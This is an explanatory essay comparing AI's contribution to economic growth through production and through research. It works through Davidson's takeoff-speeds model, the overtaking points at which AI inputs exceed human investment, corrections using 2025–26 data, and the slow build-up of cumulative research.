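# AI in production and AI in research: which adds more to economic growth, and when

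## The two channels and what it means for one to dominate

Artificial intelligence can raise economic growth by doing the work that produces goods and services, or by doing the research that makes all work more productive. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), expect most of the value to come from AI spreading through ordinary jobs. Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have emphasized science.

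Amodei predicted in October 2024 that AI would squeeze 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years (reproduced in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). Hassabis told Fortune (2026) to expect a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 or 15 years. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that faster scientific progress may outweigh every other effect of AGI (AI that can do virtually all the mental work people do).

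The two camps are partly talking about different things. Amodei and Hassabis mostly talk about cures and discoveries, while Erdil and Barnett talk about economic value and growth. A cure for a disease has a great deal of value that never shows up in gross domestic product (GDP). Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate research entirely, and used for nothing else, would likely add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use.

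### Production, generic research and AI research

The production channel is growth that comes from AI doing tasks involved in producing and delivering goods and services. For example, when an insurer puts an AI system on its claims desk, the desk settles more claims and output rises that same month. The channel also includes learning on the job. If the insurer's managers find a better way to run the desk while running it, productivity rises without anyone doing research.

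Generic research is research and development across the whole economy, except research on AI itself. An AI system that screens materials for a cheaper battery is doing generic research. Its discovery raises output only when a factory makes the batteries, which may be years later.

AI research improves AI software or the chips that AI runs on. Suppose an AI system finds a way to run an existing model on half the computation. The company that owns the model can now run twice as many AI workers on the same chips, but if it assigns all the extra workers to more AI research, the supply of everything else doesn't change. Output rises once some of them process insurance claims or work on better batteries instead. AI research therefore adds to growth through the other two uses of AI, and crediting it with separate growth of its own would count the same growth twice.

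Altman has stressed both kinds of research at different times. *Three Observations* is about science in general, whereas *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) describes faster AI research as perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy models AI in production and in AI research. Davidson left out generic research because he expected it to have a smaller economic effect than production at first.

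### Effective compute, and how growth rates add

Davidson measures the supply of AI in effective compute, the product of three components: spending on compute, compute per dollar (how much computation a dollar buys) and software efficiency (how much less computation today's algorithms need than older ones for the same result). If a company doubles its spending, buys chips that give twice the computation per dollar and uses algorithms that need half the computation, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the effective compute. Chip research raises compute per dollar, and software research raises software efficiency. Spending depends on the size of the economy and the share of it investors will commit, so the production channel also contributes to AI progress.

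When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. In Davidson's illustration, spending grows at 30 percent a year and the other two components grow at 40 percent each, so effective compute grows at 110 percent. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

The addition only works with continuous growth rates, which Davidson uses throughout. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^g over a year. The distinction hardly matters for an economy growing at 3 percent, where the yearly increase is 3.05 percent, but it matters a lot at AI's speeds. A continuous rate of 100 percent multiplies a quantity by 2.7 in a year, rather than doubling it, and a rate of 110 percent multiplies it by 3. As ordinary yearly increases, Davidson's three rates are 35, 49 and 49 percent. These add up to 133 percent, but the true yearly increase is 200 percent.

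### From labour to output

To get from inputs to output, economists usually start with the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set α at 0.7 in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. One percent more labour then gives about 0.7 percent more output, and doubling labour with capital fixed multiplies output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Growth rates add here as well, each weighted by its exponent. If labour grows at 1 percent, capital at 3 percent and TFP at 1 percent, output grows at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 1 = 2.6 percent.

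The exponent on labour is also labour's share of income. Suppose the exponent is 0.7 and ten workers produce an output of 100. One percent more labour, a tenth of a worker, adds 0.7 to output, so at the margin labour adds 7 per worker. Competing employers hire until the wage equals what the last worker adds, so the wage is 7 and the ten workers earn 70 of the 100.

This means that anyone can look up the exponent as an income share, though its value depends on what counts as "labour". Erdil and Barnett use about 0.6 for all labour in the United States, while Davidson uses 0.5 for cognitive labour worldwide and gives the other 0.5 to physical capital. The method also fails wherever people are paid less than their work adds, most clearly in research. Most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, so the research payroll understates what research contributes.

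### The task model

AI rarely replaces a whole worker at one stroke, so Davidson divides cognitive labour into tasks and weights each task by the wages people earned doing it in 2020. AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the automated share, and people do the rest:

cognitive input = L^(1−f) × C^f

C is the effective compute used to run AI systems. The value of f ranges from 0, where people do all the tasks, to 1, where AI does them all. In between, the inputs to the tasks multiply, so a shortage of any one lowers the total.

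Suppose claims handling consists of four tasks of equal weight and AI does one of them, so that f = 0.25. Using sixteen times as much AI on that task then doubles total cognitive input, since 16^0.25 = 2. That is a large increase in AI for one doubling, but effective compute can grow so fast that even a small automated share adds substantially to growth. If C grows at 100 percent a year and f is 0.1, AI adds 10 points a year to the growth of cognitive input. With Davidson's exponent of 0.5, that adds 5 points to annual output growth.

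The figure of five points a year from a tenth of cognitive tasks is somewhat suspect because it assumes that adding more AI to the same tasks stays useful. An insurer, for example, has a limited number of claims to settle. Economists describe this problem using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Cobb-Douglas fixes it at 1. At lower values, the tasks left to people limit total output.

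A rise in f brings a separate gain. If AI takes over 20 percent of cognitive tasks, the people who did them can move to the other 80 percent, so each remaining task gets 100/80 = 1.25 times as many workers. Davidson roughly estimates that GDP ends up about 25 percent larger once capital has caught up. He thinks this could be too high by a factor of two, because it ignores labour that isn't cognitive, or too low by a similar factor, because AI will probably do more work on the automated tasks than people did. This gain raises the level of output once, whereas growth in C adds to it every year.

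Effective compute also determines when the steps come. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a task once developers have done a training run large enough to produce an AI that can do it, and there is enough computation to run enough copies to replace the people doing it. An increase in effective compute therefore raises both f and C.

The same formula applies to research, with researchers in place of other workers. It also gives the overtaking point, the automated share at which growing AI inputs add more to an activity's growth than growing human investment does. Davidson puts this share at roughly a quarter for both software and chip research.

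### Returns to research

Research labour enters output by a longer road, through A, compute per dollar or software efficiency. The idea production function describes that road. Erdil and Besiroglu write it for TFP as

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is the research input. The exponent φ stands for ideas getting harder to find as productivity rises, and a λ below 1 stands for researchers getting in each other's way. For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, which means that φ times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of I. So A grows λ/φ times as fast as research input does. That ratio is r, the returns to research. Put another way, each time cumulative research input doubles, the output measure doubles r times.

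Davidson estimates r at 5.2 for compute per dollar, using data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. If cumulative chip research grew at 17 percent a year, compute per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17 = 88 percent. For software he uses 1.25, half of what progress in image recognition implied, because he doubts that researchers improve AI in general as fast as they improved results on one well-measured benchmark. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for TFP in the United States, a figure from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The last two columns of the table are calculated from r.

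| Output measure | r | Effect of doubling cumulative research | Research needed for each doubling of the measure, relative to the doubling before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 5.2 | about 37 times as high | 1.14 times as much |
| Software efficiency | 1.25 | 2.4 times as high | 1.7 times as much |
| TFP, United States | 0.32 | 1.25 times as high | 8.7 times as much |

The estimates for AI are imprecise. Davidson's figure for chips falls from 7.1 for 1970–2008 to 4.3 for 2008–2018, and his range for software is 0.8 to 5. The rows also don't rank the three kinds of research by value, because doubling TFP doubles the whole economy's output from the same labour and capital, while doubling compute per dollar makes one input cheaper.

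Cumulative research is all the research done so far, so a laboratory that doubles its staff today will take some years to double its cumulative research.

### Four meanings of "dominates"

People who say one channel dominates may mean that it accounts for more of current GDP growth, that one more unit of AI labour would add more in that channel, that shutting it off would cause a larger loss, or that it matters more strategically. Which channel dominates can depend on the meaning used, even within a single economy.

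In an economy where AI does 4 percent of cognitive tasks in production and effective compute grows at 110 percent a year, the formulas above imply that AI in production adds 0.5 × 0.04 × 110 = 2.2 points to growth. If discoveries that AI made in generic research add another 0.3 points, production is by far the larger channel by share of current growth. This measure has no separate entry for AI research, although AI research plays a large part in the 110 percent growth in effective compute. Erdil and Barnett are using this measure when they argue that automation of tasks outside research will always be the main channel, even after AI can do research unaided.

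Now suppose the same economy has 20,000 production workers and 1,000 researchers, all on equal pay, and gains ten AI workers. Suppose also that 1 percent more production labour raises output by 0.6 percent, and 1 percent more research eventually raises it by 0.12 percent. These proportions are close to the ones Erdil and Barnett give for the United States. Ten more researchers are 1 percent more research and eventually add 0.12 percent to output. Ten more production workers are only 0.05 percent more production labour and add 0.03 percent. The gain from research is four times as large, though it arrives over years and is partly due to the laboratories and equipment that researchers use.

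Erdil and Barnett reach the opposite conclusion from much the same numbers because they ask about automating labour wholesale. Doubling all production labour raises output by about 52 percent, while doubling all research raises it by about 9 percent. The earlier calculation is relevant to a company with a few AI workers to place, but the wholesale one better fits a world in which AI labour is cheap and plentiful.

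If we measure a channel's contribution by how much output falls without it, the answer depends on how long it has been gone. Removing AI from production lowers output at once, and people have to go back to the tasks they had left. Removing it from generic research has no immediate effect, because factories go on making the batteries they already know how to make, but the loss builds up slowly. The eventual size of that loss is disputed, and it depends mainly on how fully AI can replace people. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) presents a model in which automating production cannot sustain long-run growth without matching innovation, which would make research the greater loss in the end. Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant in one of their models and still get growth above 30 percent a year, provided that AI workers can replace human ones and cost little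 enough. Firms in that model buy AI workers as they buy machines, out of last year's output, so labour and capital grow together and neither runs short.

The losses from shutting off each channel also overlap. Suppose AI research has doubled AI's output in production. Removing the results of that research then eliminates half of that output, and removing AI from production eliminates all of it. The two losses add up to 150 percent of AI's output, so they aren't shares of a total.

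A channel's strategic weight is the advantage that a lead in it gives a company or a state, regardless of its effect on GDP. Davidson put spending on AI software research at about 0.02 percent of world output in 2022, far too little to show up in growth figures. He also argues that if software improvements speed up further software improvements enough, a lead of a few months could become a large advantage in capability without waiting for new chips. He forecasts capability separately from economic impact partly because regulation might keep AI out of ordinary goods and services but not out of software research.

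Hassabis has thought in this order since 2010, when he pitched DeepMind to investors with a plan to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). Altman's remark about faster AI research is easiest to defend as a claim about strategic importance. Read that way, it could be true even in a year when production accounted for nearly all the growth from AI.

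## When AI adds more to AI progress than rising human investment does

A company that wants better AI can hire more researchers, buy more chips or give some of the research to AI. While AI does few of the tasks, growth in staff and budgets adds more to progress than AI does. Davidson estimated that AI starts to add more when it does about 25 percent of cognitive tasks for both software and chip research, and 45 percent for spending on compute.

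The calculation takes a few lines and is a by-product of a larger forecast. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. To do so, he had to forecast how fast people would increase their investment in AI. He based these investment forecasts mostly on data that end between 2018 and 2022, and called them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

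### Davidson's forecasts of investment

Davidson expected investment to speed up after a "wake up", when governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies realise that AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. When he wrote, the world spent roughly $20 billion a year on AI chips and $70 billion on all chip research, so he saw a lot of room for spending to grow. His forecasts cover the years after the "wake up".

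Davidson forecast that software research would grow 25 percent a year. He started from Tamay Besiroglu's author counts for machine-learning papers, which imply that research input grew 20 percent a year in computer vision between 2012 and 2020, 36 percent in language processing and 42 percent in work on graphs. Davidson thought these rates looked high. He based his forecast on the 20 percent figure because he had already used it to estimate the returns to software research, then added a little for the extra demand.

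Chip research had been growing at only 4 or 5 percent a year, so he looked for cases where research budgets grew quickly, and settled on a rate of 17 percent. American spending on defence research grew at 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962. Space research grew at 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Nvidia's research budget grew at 19 percent a year between 2016 and 2021, and that of ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, grew at 17 percent.

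His 22 percent figure for spending on compute is a forecast of how many more chips the world can make, because he ignored any rise in chip prices. He averaged three rough guides: the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the growth of munitions output in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

Davidson's growth estimates had wide margins. He would have been surprised by a rate outside 15 to 40 percent for software research, 8 to 35 percent for chip research, or 10 to 40 percent for spending on compute.

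He also needed a growth rate for effective compute, and used a "ballpark figure" of 100 percent. That is between the totals from his own forecasts, which are 78 percent at first and 141 percent once faster chip research has had its full effect on compute per dollar. The 78 percent consists of 22 points from spending, 25 from compute per dollar at its recent pace, and 31 from software efficiency.

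### Deriving the overtaking points

Software research follows the task formula, with L for researchers and C for the effective compute that runs AI doing research. The exponents become weights on the growth rates:

growth of research input = (1 − f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

AI therefore adds f × 100 points a year. Davidson compared this with the 25 points he expected from human investment. The two are equal when f is 0.25.

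Chip research also needs physical equipment to test materials and new designs. Davidson assigned 30 percent of the tasks to equipment and assumed AI can't take them over. That leaves an exponent of 0.7 on cognitive work, so AI adds 0.7 × f × 100 points. This exceeds 17 when f passes 0.24. Davidson rounded that threshold to 0.25.

The calculation for compute spending takes an extra step, because AI affects that spending through the size of the economy. Davidson assumed that each point AI adds to the growth of world output also adds a point to the growth of spending on chips. If AI raises world growth from 3 to 5 percent, growth in chip spending rises from 22 to 24 percent. He considered this conservative, since a world short of chips would probably use a disproportionate amount of AI to make them. Capital does half the tasks in production, so AI adds 0.5 × f × 100 points. This exceeds the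 22 points of growth without AI when f passes 0.44, or roughly 0.45.

Spending comes last mainly because AI in this model replaces cognitive work but not machines, and machines do 50 percent of the tasks in production, 30 percent in chip research and none in software research. If machines did none of the tasks in production either, the overtaking point for spending would be 0.22, slightly below the one for software. The value of f also refers to a different set of tasks in each case. For spending, AI has to do 45 percent of cognitive work across the whole economy, including in hospitals, schools and government offices, while for software research it only has to do a quarter of the work in one small and unusually computerised field.

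### Correcting the human contribution

There is a mistake in the comparison, although a fairly small one. Davidson set AI's contribution against the full 25 points from human investment, but his formula multiplies the growth of human research by 1 − f. As AI takes over tasks, additional researchers have fewer tasks to speed up. When f is 0.25, human research adds only 0.75 × 25 = 19 points while AI adds 25, so AI has already overtaken it. The two contributions are equal when

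f × 100 = (1 − f) × 25

which gives f = 25/125 = 0.20.

The same correction is smaller for chip research, because part of the budget goes to equipment, which keeps its full weight. If labour and equipment both grow at 17 percent, human investment adds 17 − 11.9f points and AI adds 70f, so the two are equal when f is 0.21. For spending on compute, human investment adds 22 − 11f points and AI adds 50f, so they are equal when f is 0.36. This last figure is rougher than the others because Davidson's 22 percent is a guess about how fast factories can expand, and he didn't derive it from separate growth rates for labour and capital.

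| Activity | Tasks done by capital | Growth of human investment | Davidson's overtaking point | Corrected overtaking point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Chip research | 30% | 17% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Spending on compute | 50% | 22% | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Davidson mentioned the shrinking human contribution in a footnote. He thought an error in the other direction was larger, because the formula lets plentiful AI work make up for scarce human work too easily. Allowing for both, he guessed that about 0.35 was more realistic for software.

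These calculations also leave out the gain from automating new tasks. If AI takes over another 5 percent of research tasks during a year and does ten times as much work on them as people did, the formula multiplies total research input by 10^0.05, or about 1.12. Counting that gain as AI's would lower the corrected software point from 0.20 to 0.11. If AI does only twice as much work on the new tasks, the gain is about 3.5 percent and the point is 0.17. A laboratory that is automating quickly would therefore reach its overtaking point sooner than one that automated the same share of tasks years ago.

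Growth in software research input rises steadily with f, with no jump at the overtaking point. With Davidson's numbers, it is 25 percent a year when f is zero, 32.5 percent when f is 0.1, 40 percent at 0.2 and 47.5 percent at 0.3. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, say they study AI's effect on AI research to learn whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than they already do. The overtaking point, where growth in AI inputs becomes the larger of the two contributions, isn't a very useful threshold for that purpose, because research speeds up as soon as f begins to rise.

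### Who is responsible for the growth in AI inputs

The calculation attributes all the growth in effective compute to AI, but much of that growth comes from human investment. When a company buys twice as many chips and runs twice as many AI researchers on them, the formula counts a large contribution from AI, even though people decided to buy the chips and paid for them.

In Davidson's ballpark case, about 22 of the 100 points of growth in effective compute come from spending. Moving those points to the human side changes the equation for software to

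f × 78 = (1 − f) × 25 + f × 22

and the overtaking point rises from 0.20 to 0.31.

The other 78 points come from better chips and software, and people still do most of the research behind those. At the corrected overtaking point, software research input grows at 40 percent a year, with AI and people each adding 20 points. About 4 of AI's 20 points come from spending on chips, and the other 16 come from better chips and software. If AI and people contribute equally to the research behind those 16, only about 8 of the original 40 points come from AI's own work. The true figure is probably lower, because today's chips and algorithms came from earlier research in which AI did less.

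Davidson saw a version of this problem when he tried to measure how much work AI does. If output equals the number of people times the number of AIs, removing either one removes all the output, so there is no natural way to divide it between them. He could compare their contributions to growth because the growth rates of the two inputs can be added. But we can only see from the sum which input grew, not who made it grow.

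The difference matters if people stop increasing their investment. Suppose the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed, AI does 20 percent of software research, and software becomes 10 percent more efficient. Research input then rises by about 2 percent. With Davidson's returns of 1.25, this eventually makes software another 2.5 percent more efficient, which leads to a further gain of about 0.6 percent, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero. AI has reached the overtaking point in this example, but progress still depends on people adding researchers and chips. Self-sustaining growth would require a much higher automated share and sufficiently good returns to research.

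### Delays in chip research

Even when AI adds more than people do to the growth of chip research, growth in compute per dollar may take several years to reflect this, because cumulative research includes decades of past work. Suppose annual chip research has long grown at 5 percent and suddenly starts growing at 17 percent. Cumulative research grows at 8 percent after five years, 12 percent after ten and 16 percent after twenty. With Davidson's returns of 5.2, growth in compute per dollar rises from 26 percent at the start to 44 percent after five years, 61 percent after ten and 82 percent after twenty. He estimated that this growth would take more than ten years to reach its new pace.

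A sudden jump in the research budget would shorten the delay. If chip companies doubled their research this year, the growth rate of cumulative research would immediately rise from 5 percent to 10 percent. Davidson worried that his model was too conservative because it allowed for faster growth but not for a jump. Either way, the delay is shorter for software, because its annual research was already growing at around 20 percent and a rise to 25 percent changes the cumulative rate only slightly.

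Chipmakers then have to manufacture any new chip design, which may require new equipment, whereas a company can install better software on all its existing chips at once. Davidson found estimates of two to five years for building a chip factory. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a very large data centre, drawing a gigawatt of power, takes about two years to build.

New chips also join a large stock of old ones. In one estimate, Davidson assumed the stock was twice a year's production. If the next year's chips are all twice as good and none of the old ones wear out, total computing power after a year is four units instead of three, an increase of a third. These gains also come in bursts. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became most of new spending.

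### Recalculating with growth rates from 2025 and 2026

Spending on AI has grown much faster than Davidson forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in capital spending by the companies that own the largest data centres at about 70 percent a year. That is a continuous rate of 53 percent, compared with his forecast of 22 and his upper margin of 40. The comparison is slightly unfair because he forecast the output of all the world's chip factories, and AI chip output can grow faster than that for a while by taking factory space from other chips.

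Compute per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, or 40 percent as a continuous rate. Combined with the growth in spending, that implies 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5 times as much new computing power each year. Epoch's figure for AI chips sold since 2024 also shows growth of 2.5 times a year.

The total in operation has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the installed capacity of leading AI chips would grow 2.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Figures for individual companies are more tentative, and OpenAI's total combines research, training and serving customers. There seems to be no good public estimate of C in the formula, the computation used to run AI that does research.

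The best-known growth rate in AI, that of the computation used to train the largest language models, is the wrong one to use here because training mainly raises f, whereas C depends on how many copies of the AI companies can run. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with Epoch AI giving a range of four to six. It can grow faster than the total stock of chips for some time, since a single large training run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity when Epoch AI made its projections. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to running chips for longer. It expects this to stop helping around 2027, when runs reach nine months and extending them further no longer makes economic sense.

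The calculation below has to rely on older numbers for software efficiency. The low case uses Davidson's forecast of 31 percent a year. The middle case uses 52 percent, the annual rate at which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell between 2012 and 2020. Davidson believed that other benchmarks showed efficiency doubling every one or two years, and the high case uses the faster pace, which is a continuous rate of 69 percent a year.

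The table redoes Davidson's calculations with these growth rates and a corrected human contribution. It keeps his forecasts of 25 percent for software research and 17 percent for chip research, but replaces his 22 percent for spending with the actual 53 percent. All growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Case | Growth of computing power | Growth of software efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Software research | Chip research | Spending on compute |
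|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: new AI chips | 92% | 31% | 123% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Middle: world stock | 110% | 52% | 162% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| High: OpenAI | 139% | 69% | 208% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

The overtaking points for research fall from about 0.20 to between 0.11 and 0.17, because AI inputs are growing faster than Davidson assumed. The point for spending rises from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.60. Investors have been increasing their spending so quickly that AI would need to do around half of the economy's cognitive work before its effect on output could match that increase. The 0.41 figure relies on the doubtful assumption that AI across the whole economy grows as fast as OpenAI's computing power.

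Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Davidson's model caps spending at 10 percent of world output. At the current pace, spending would reach that cap in a little over four years if output stayed constant. Some of the money also goes to higher prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026, so companies that rent had to spend about 30 percent more for the same computation.

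Epoch also considers a stage at which the leading AI companies hold most of the world's AI chips, so their computing power can grow only as fast as the world total. Quadrupling it each year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Spending on compute would then depend on AI's contribution to output, as in Davidson's third sum. If spending growth fell back to his 22 percent, while compute per dollar still grew at 40 percent and software efficiency at 52 percent, the overtaking point would be 0.18 for software research and 0.32 for spending.

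### What changes the answer most

The definition of human investment matters more than the growth rates. The next table starts from the middle case for software research and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Overtaking point for software research |
|---|---|
| Middle case | 0.13 |
| Human research grows at 15% a year | 0.08 |
| Human research grows at 40% a year | 0.20 |
| AI research goes from 1% to 10% of all computing power in three years | 0.09 |
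| Experiments make up 30% of software research | 0.39 |
| Growth in chip spending counts as human investment | 0.53 |

The 15 and 40 percent are the ends of Davidson's range for human research. The shift of computing power into AI research also comes from Davidson. In his full model, the share of computing power that runs AI doing software research rises very rapidly to about 10 percent after the wake-up. Going from 1 to 10 percent over three years would add 77 percentage points a year to the growth of C until the shift was complete.

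The computation used in experiments makes a bigger difference. Software researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computation however good the researcher is. Davidson left this out of his simple calculation, although his full model gives a fixed share of the research to physical computation. Suppose that share is 30 percent, the same as for equipment in chip research, and that computing power for experiments grows at 110 percent a year. Experiments then add 33 percentage points to the annual growth of research input, more than the growth in human researchers adds. If spending on experiments counts as human investment, AI has to do 39 percent of the cognitive tasks before it adds more than human investment does.

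Counting all growth in chip spending as human investment changes the overtaking point the most. It also reverses the usual pattern, in which faster growth in AI inputs brings an earlier overtaking point. OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's, which gave it the lowest overtaking point for software research in the earlier table, 0.11. But most of that growth came from spending, and counting that part as human investment raises the point to 0.71.

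## Why AI labour raises output sooner through production than through research

In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains why his model leaves out generic research. Doubling all the inputs to production doubles output at once, but doubling all the research an economy has ever done less than doubles TFP. Even if the economy doubles its yearly research overnight, the cumulative total still takes many years to double.

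The claim about production is nearly true by definition, because a second factory with the same machines and staff should make as much as the first. The claims about research depend on how much a given amount of research raises total factor productivity (TFP), and on how fast research has been growing.

### The returns to research in the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares research effort in the United States with TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s. It measures effort by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films.

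Research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth stayed level or fell slightly, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues also found that growth per researcher fell by about 5 percent a year for seed yields and about 10 percent a year in the average company they studied.

Dividing TFP growth by research growth in these figures gives a rough estimate of r, the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of 0.32, which corresponds to TFP growth of 0.32 × 4.3 = 1.4 percent a year. Davidson rounds r to a third.

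The estimate could easily be too high. Some TFP growth comes from workers and capital moving to better-run firms rather than from research. American companies also use foreign discoveries, and if research abroad has grown faster than research at home, the true input has grown by more than 4.3 percent a year. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) puts recent American productivity growth at 0.8 percent a year, which would lower r to 0.19. But that figure covers only one decade, and economists disagree about whether the slowdown is permanent.

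Research has become less productive even if it mostly pays off by opening new fields, as when engineers run out of ways to improve the steam engine and someone invents the electric motor. Bloom and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which all growth comes from new product lines and nobody can improve an existing one. The decline remains in that case, because the economy as a whole still needed 23 times as much research to keep growing at much the same pace.

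Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* rejects the usual explanation for why the extra researchers achieved little. If the cause wouldn't apply to AI, AI research labour could have returns above 0.32.

### What happens after a doubling

Suppose that research has grown at 4 percent a year for a long time. The accumulated total is then 1/0.04 = 25 times the current year's research. If the yearly amount suddenly doubles and then goes on growing at 4 percent, the extra research in the first year adds only about a twenty-fifth to the total. After t years, the ratio of cumulative research to its old trend is

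2 − e^(−0.04t)

This ratio is 1.18 after five years and doesn't reach 1.5 until the eighteenth year. Raising it to the power of 0.32 gives TFP relative to its own trend.

| Years after yearly research doubles | Cumulative research above trend | TFP above trend | TFP above trend, with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 18% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 33% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 55% | 15% | 11% |
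| 50 | 86% | 22% | 19% |
| Long run | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The last column allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Davidson guesses that the amount of useful research done in a year is proportional to the number of researchers to the power of two thirds, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies useful research by 1.59. To explain past TFP growth, each unit of useful research must then have been worth more than it seemed. In the example, r rises from 0.32 to 0.48 when measured per unit of useful research. The smaller gain in useful research and the higher r cancel in the long run, but duplication makes the wait longer.

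Now suppose AI doubles the cognitive labour in production instead, while the stock of machines and buildings stays the same. With Davidson's exponent of 0.5, output rises by 41 percent (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). This is less than the doubling in his footnote because AI adds labour but not capital. It is still more than the 25 percent long-run gain from research, and it comes as soon as the AI workers start.

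A richer economy also invests more, which enlarges both gains. If capital eventually grows in proportion to output, doubling cognitive labour in production raises output by 100 percent, and doubling research raises it by 56 percent. The gap therefore remains when capital can grow, although the extra capital takes time to build in either case.

The timing doesn't depend much on the dispute about ideas either. Under the assumption most favourable to research, the growth obtained per researcher never falls, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles TFP growth, from about 1.3 to 2.6 percent a year in this example. Even then, research needs about 27 years to add the 41 percent that production adds immediately. After that, research adds more than production and its lead keeps growing, so the dispute matters a great deal for the long run but very little for the first decade.

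"Immediately" applies only if companies have already fitted AI into their work. Davidson counts a task as one AI can readily do if the necessary changes would be profitable and would take less than a year for an organisation that prioritised them. His model has no further delay before the AI is used, though he acknowledges that regulation or resistance from existing firms could add one.

### When AI labour keeps growing

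A single doubling is a useful test, but effective compute grows every year. In production, the growth of AI labour adds this much to output growth:

(1 − capital share) × f × growth of C

For research, the expression has the same form but is multiplied by r:

r × (1 − capital share) × f × growth of C

Each activity has its own capital share and automated share f. The research formula holds only once cumulative research grows as fast as yearly research.

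Davidson's capital share of 0.3 for chip research also suits generic research, since he took it from data on research and development in general. If effective compute grows at the same rate in both activities, production adds 0.5 × f times that rate, where f is the automated share, and research adds 0.32 × 0.7 × f = 0.22 × f times that rate. To match production, research needs an automated share 2.2 times as large.

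That condition becomes impossible to meet once AI does about 45 percent of the cognitive tasks in production, because AI would then have to do more than 100 percent of the tasks in research. The condition is easiest to meet early on, when AI does few of the tasks in production, but that is also when cumulative research has had the least time to grow in response.

Suppose AI does 10 percent of the cognitive tasks in each activity and effective compute grows at 100 percent a year. Production grows 5 percentage points a year faster from the start. The amount of research done each year starts to grow 7 points faster, at 11 percent instead of 4, if we ignore the slightly smaller part that people now play. But the total amount of research accumulated over time speeds up much more gradually.

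| Years after AI labour starts growing | Points added to annual growth by production | Points added by research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Long run | 5 | 2.2 |

The automated share probably wouldn't stay at 10 percent for twenty years while AI labour grew this fast, and the lag shortens as research speeds up. If AI did half the cognitive tasks in research, yearly research would grow at 39 percent, and soon there would be more new research than old. TFP growth would get 83 percent of its eventual boost within ten years, compared with 42 percent in the slower case. The argument based on the amount of past research is therefore strongest for the early stages of automation, which is the period Davidson had in mind.

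The comparison is quite sensitive to the returns to research. With Davidson's capital shares, the required ratio is 0.71 divided by r.

| Returns to research (r) | Automated share that research needs, relative to production |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | 3.8 times as large |
| 0.32 | 2.2 times as large |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as large |
| 0.71 | equal |
| 1 | 0.71 times as large |

Returns to research would have to be more than double the usual estimate for research to match production when the same share of each is automated. Estimates for AI software and chips exceed that level, but they measure progress in one input rather than in the whole economy.

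The capital share of research makes less difference. The data Davidson used put labour's share of research costs between 65 and 90 percent, depending on how one classifies certain expenses. With r at 0.32, the required ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.7 across that range. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated lower capital shares for US university science and engineering, of 3 to 20 percent, which give ratios between 1.6 and 2.0.

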